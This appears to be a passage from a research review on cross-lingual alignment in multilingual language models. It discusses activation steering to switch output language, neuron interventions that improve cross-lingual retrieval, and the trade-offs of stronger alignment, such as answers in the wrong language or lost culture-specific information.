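The opposite experiment shifts the language component. Lopo, Habibi and colleagues (2025), in *Language Surgery in Multilingual Large Language Models*, used the middle layer of Qwen 2.5 0.5B, a very small decoder. They found the directions that best separate languages and averaged each language's sentences along them to get a vector $v$ for that language. To switch from English to Indonesian, they changed each hidden state $h$ to

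$$h' = h + \alpha\,(v_{\text{Indonesian}} - v_{\text{English}})$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the shift. They applied it to the prompt, to the generated text or to both.

The shift worked well for choosing the output language. When an English prompt asked for an answer in another language, the base model scored 29.4 out of 100 for answering in the right one. Five worked examples in the prompt raised the score to 56.8, and the shift raised it to 78.9. In the instruct version, the shift raised the score from 63.0 to 81.5. Vectors from the base model worked about as well in the instruct model as its own vectors did, so further training had left the language directions largely intact.

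The claim that meaning survives the shift has weaker support. Native speakers rated 30 answers per direction from 1 to 5. Indonesian answers scored 1.83 for naturalness when the prompts were in Indonesian and 2.77 when they were in English, but Thai answers fell from 1.70 with Thai prompts to 1.10 with English ones. Average correctness ratings were at most 2.07 in every condition, including ordinary English. With so few correct answers, it is hard to tell whether the shift preserves meaning. In one published example, an Indonesian request for a letter to a lawyer about a traffic ticket produced rambling English about two candidates and a street with lights.

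Adding a constant offset to a model's representations can change the output language completely while barely affecting retrieval, because the offset can leave the ranking unchanged when all the candidates are in one language.

Other changes raise the retrieval score directly. In *Steering into New Embedding Spaces*, Sundar, Williamson and colleagues (2025) identified neurons associated with a language and altered their activity while the model ran. Without any training, this brought translations closer together and up to doubled top-1 accuracy on cross-lingual retrieval. An intervention can therefore raise the score easily, but the abstract reports a gain only on retrieval, so it remains unclear whether the model would also answer questions better.

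Interventions that raise alignment can also make a model worse in some ways. *LinguaMap* distinguishes two kinds of failure: a correct answer in the wrong language, and a wrong answer in the right language to a question the model could solve only in English. Stronger alignment might reduce the second kind and increase the first. An accuracy score that ignores the language of the answer would not show that increase. Qwen's drop in Icelandic after alignment training may be an example, but COMET can't show whether the model wrote worse Icelandic or switched to another language.

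Bandarkar and colleagues, citing *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment* (2025), mention that stronger alignment can also remove information specific to a language or culture. For example, someone who asks in Japanese which number to call for an ambulance probably needs 119, but a model that treated the question exactly like its English translation might answer 911.
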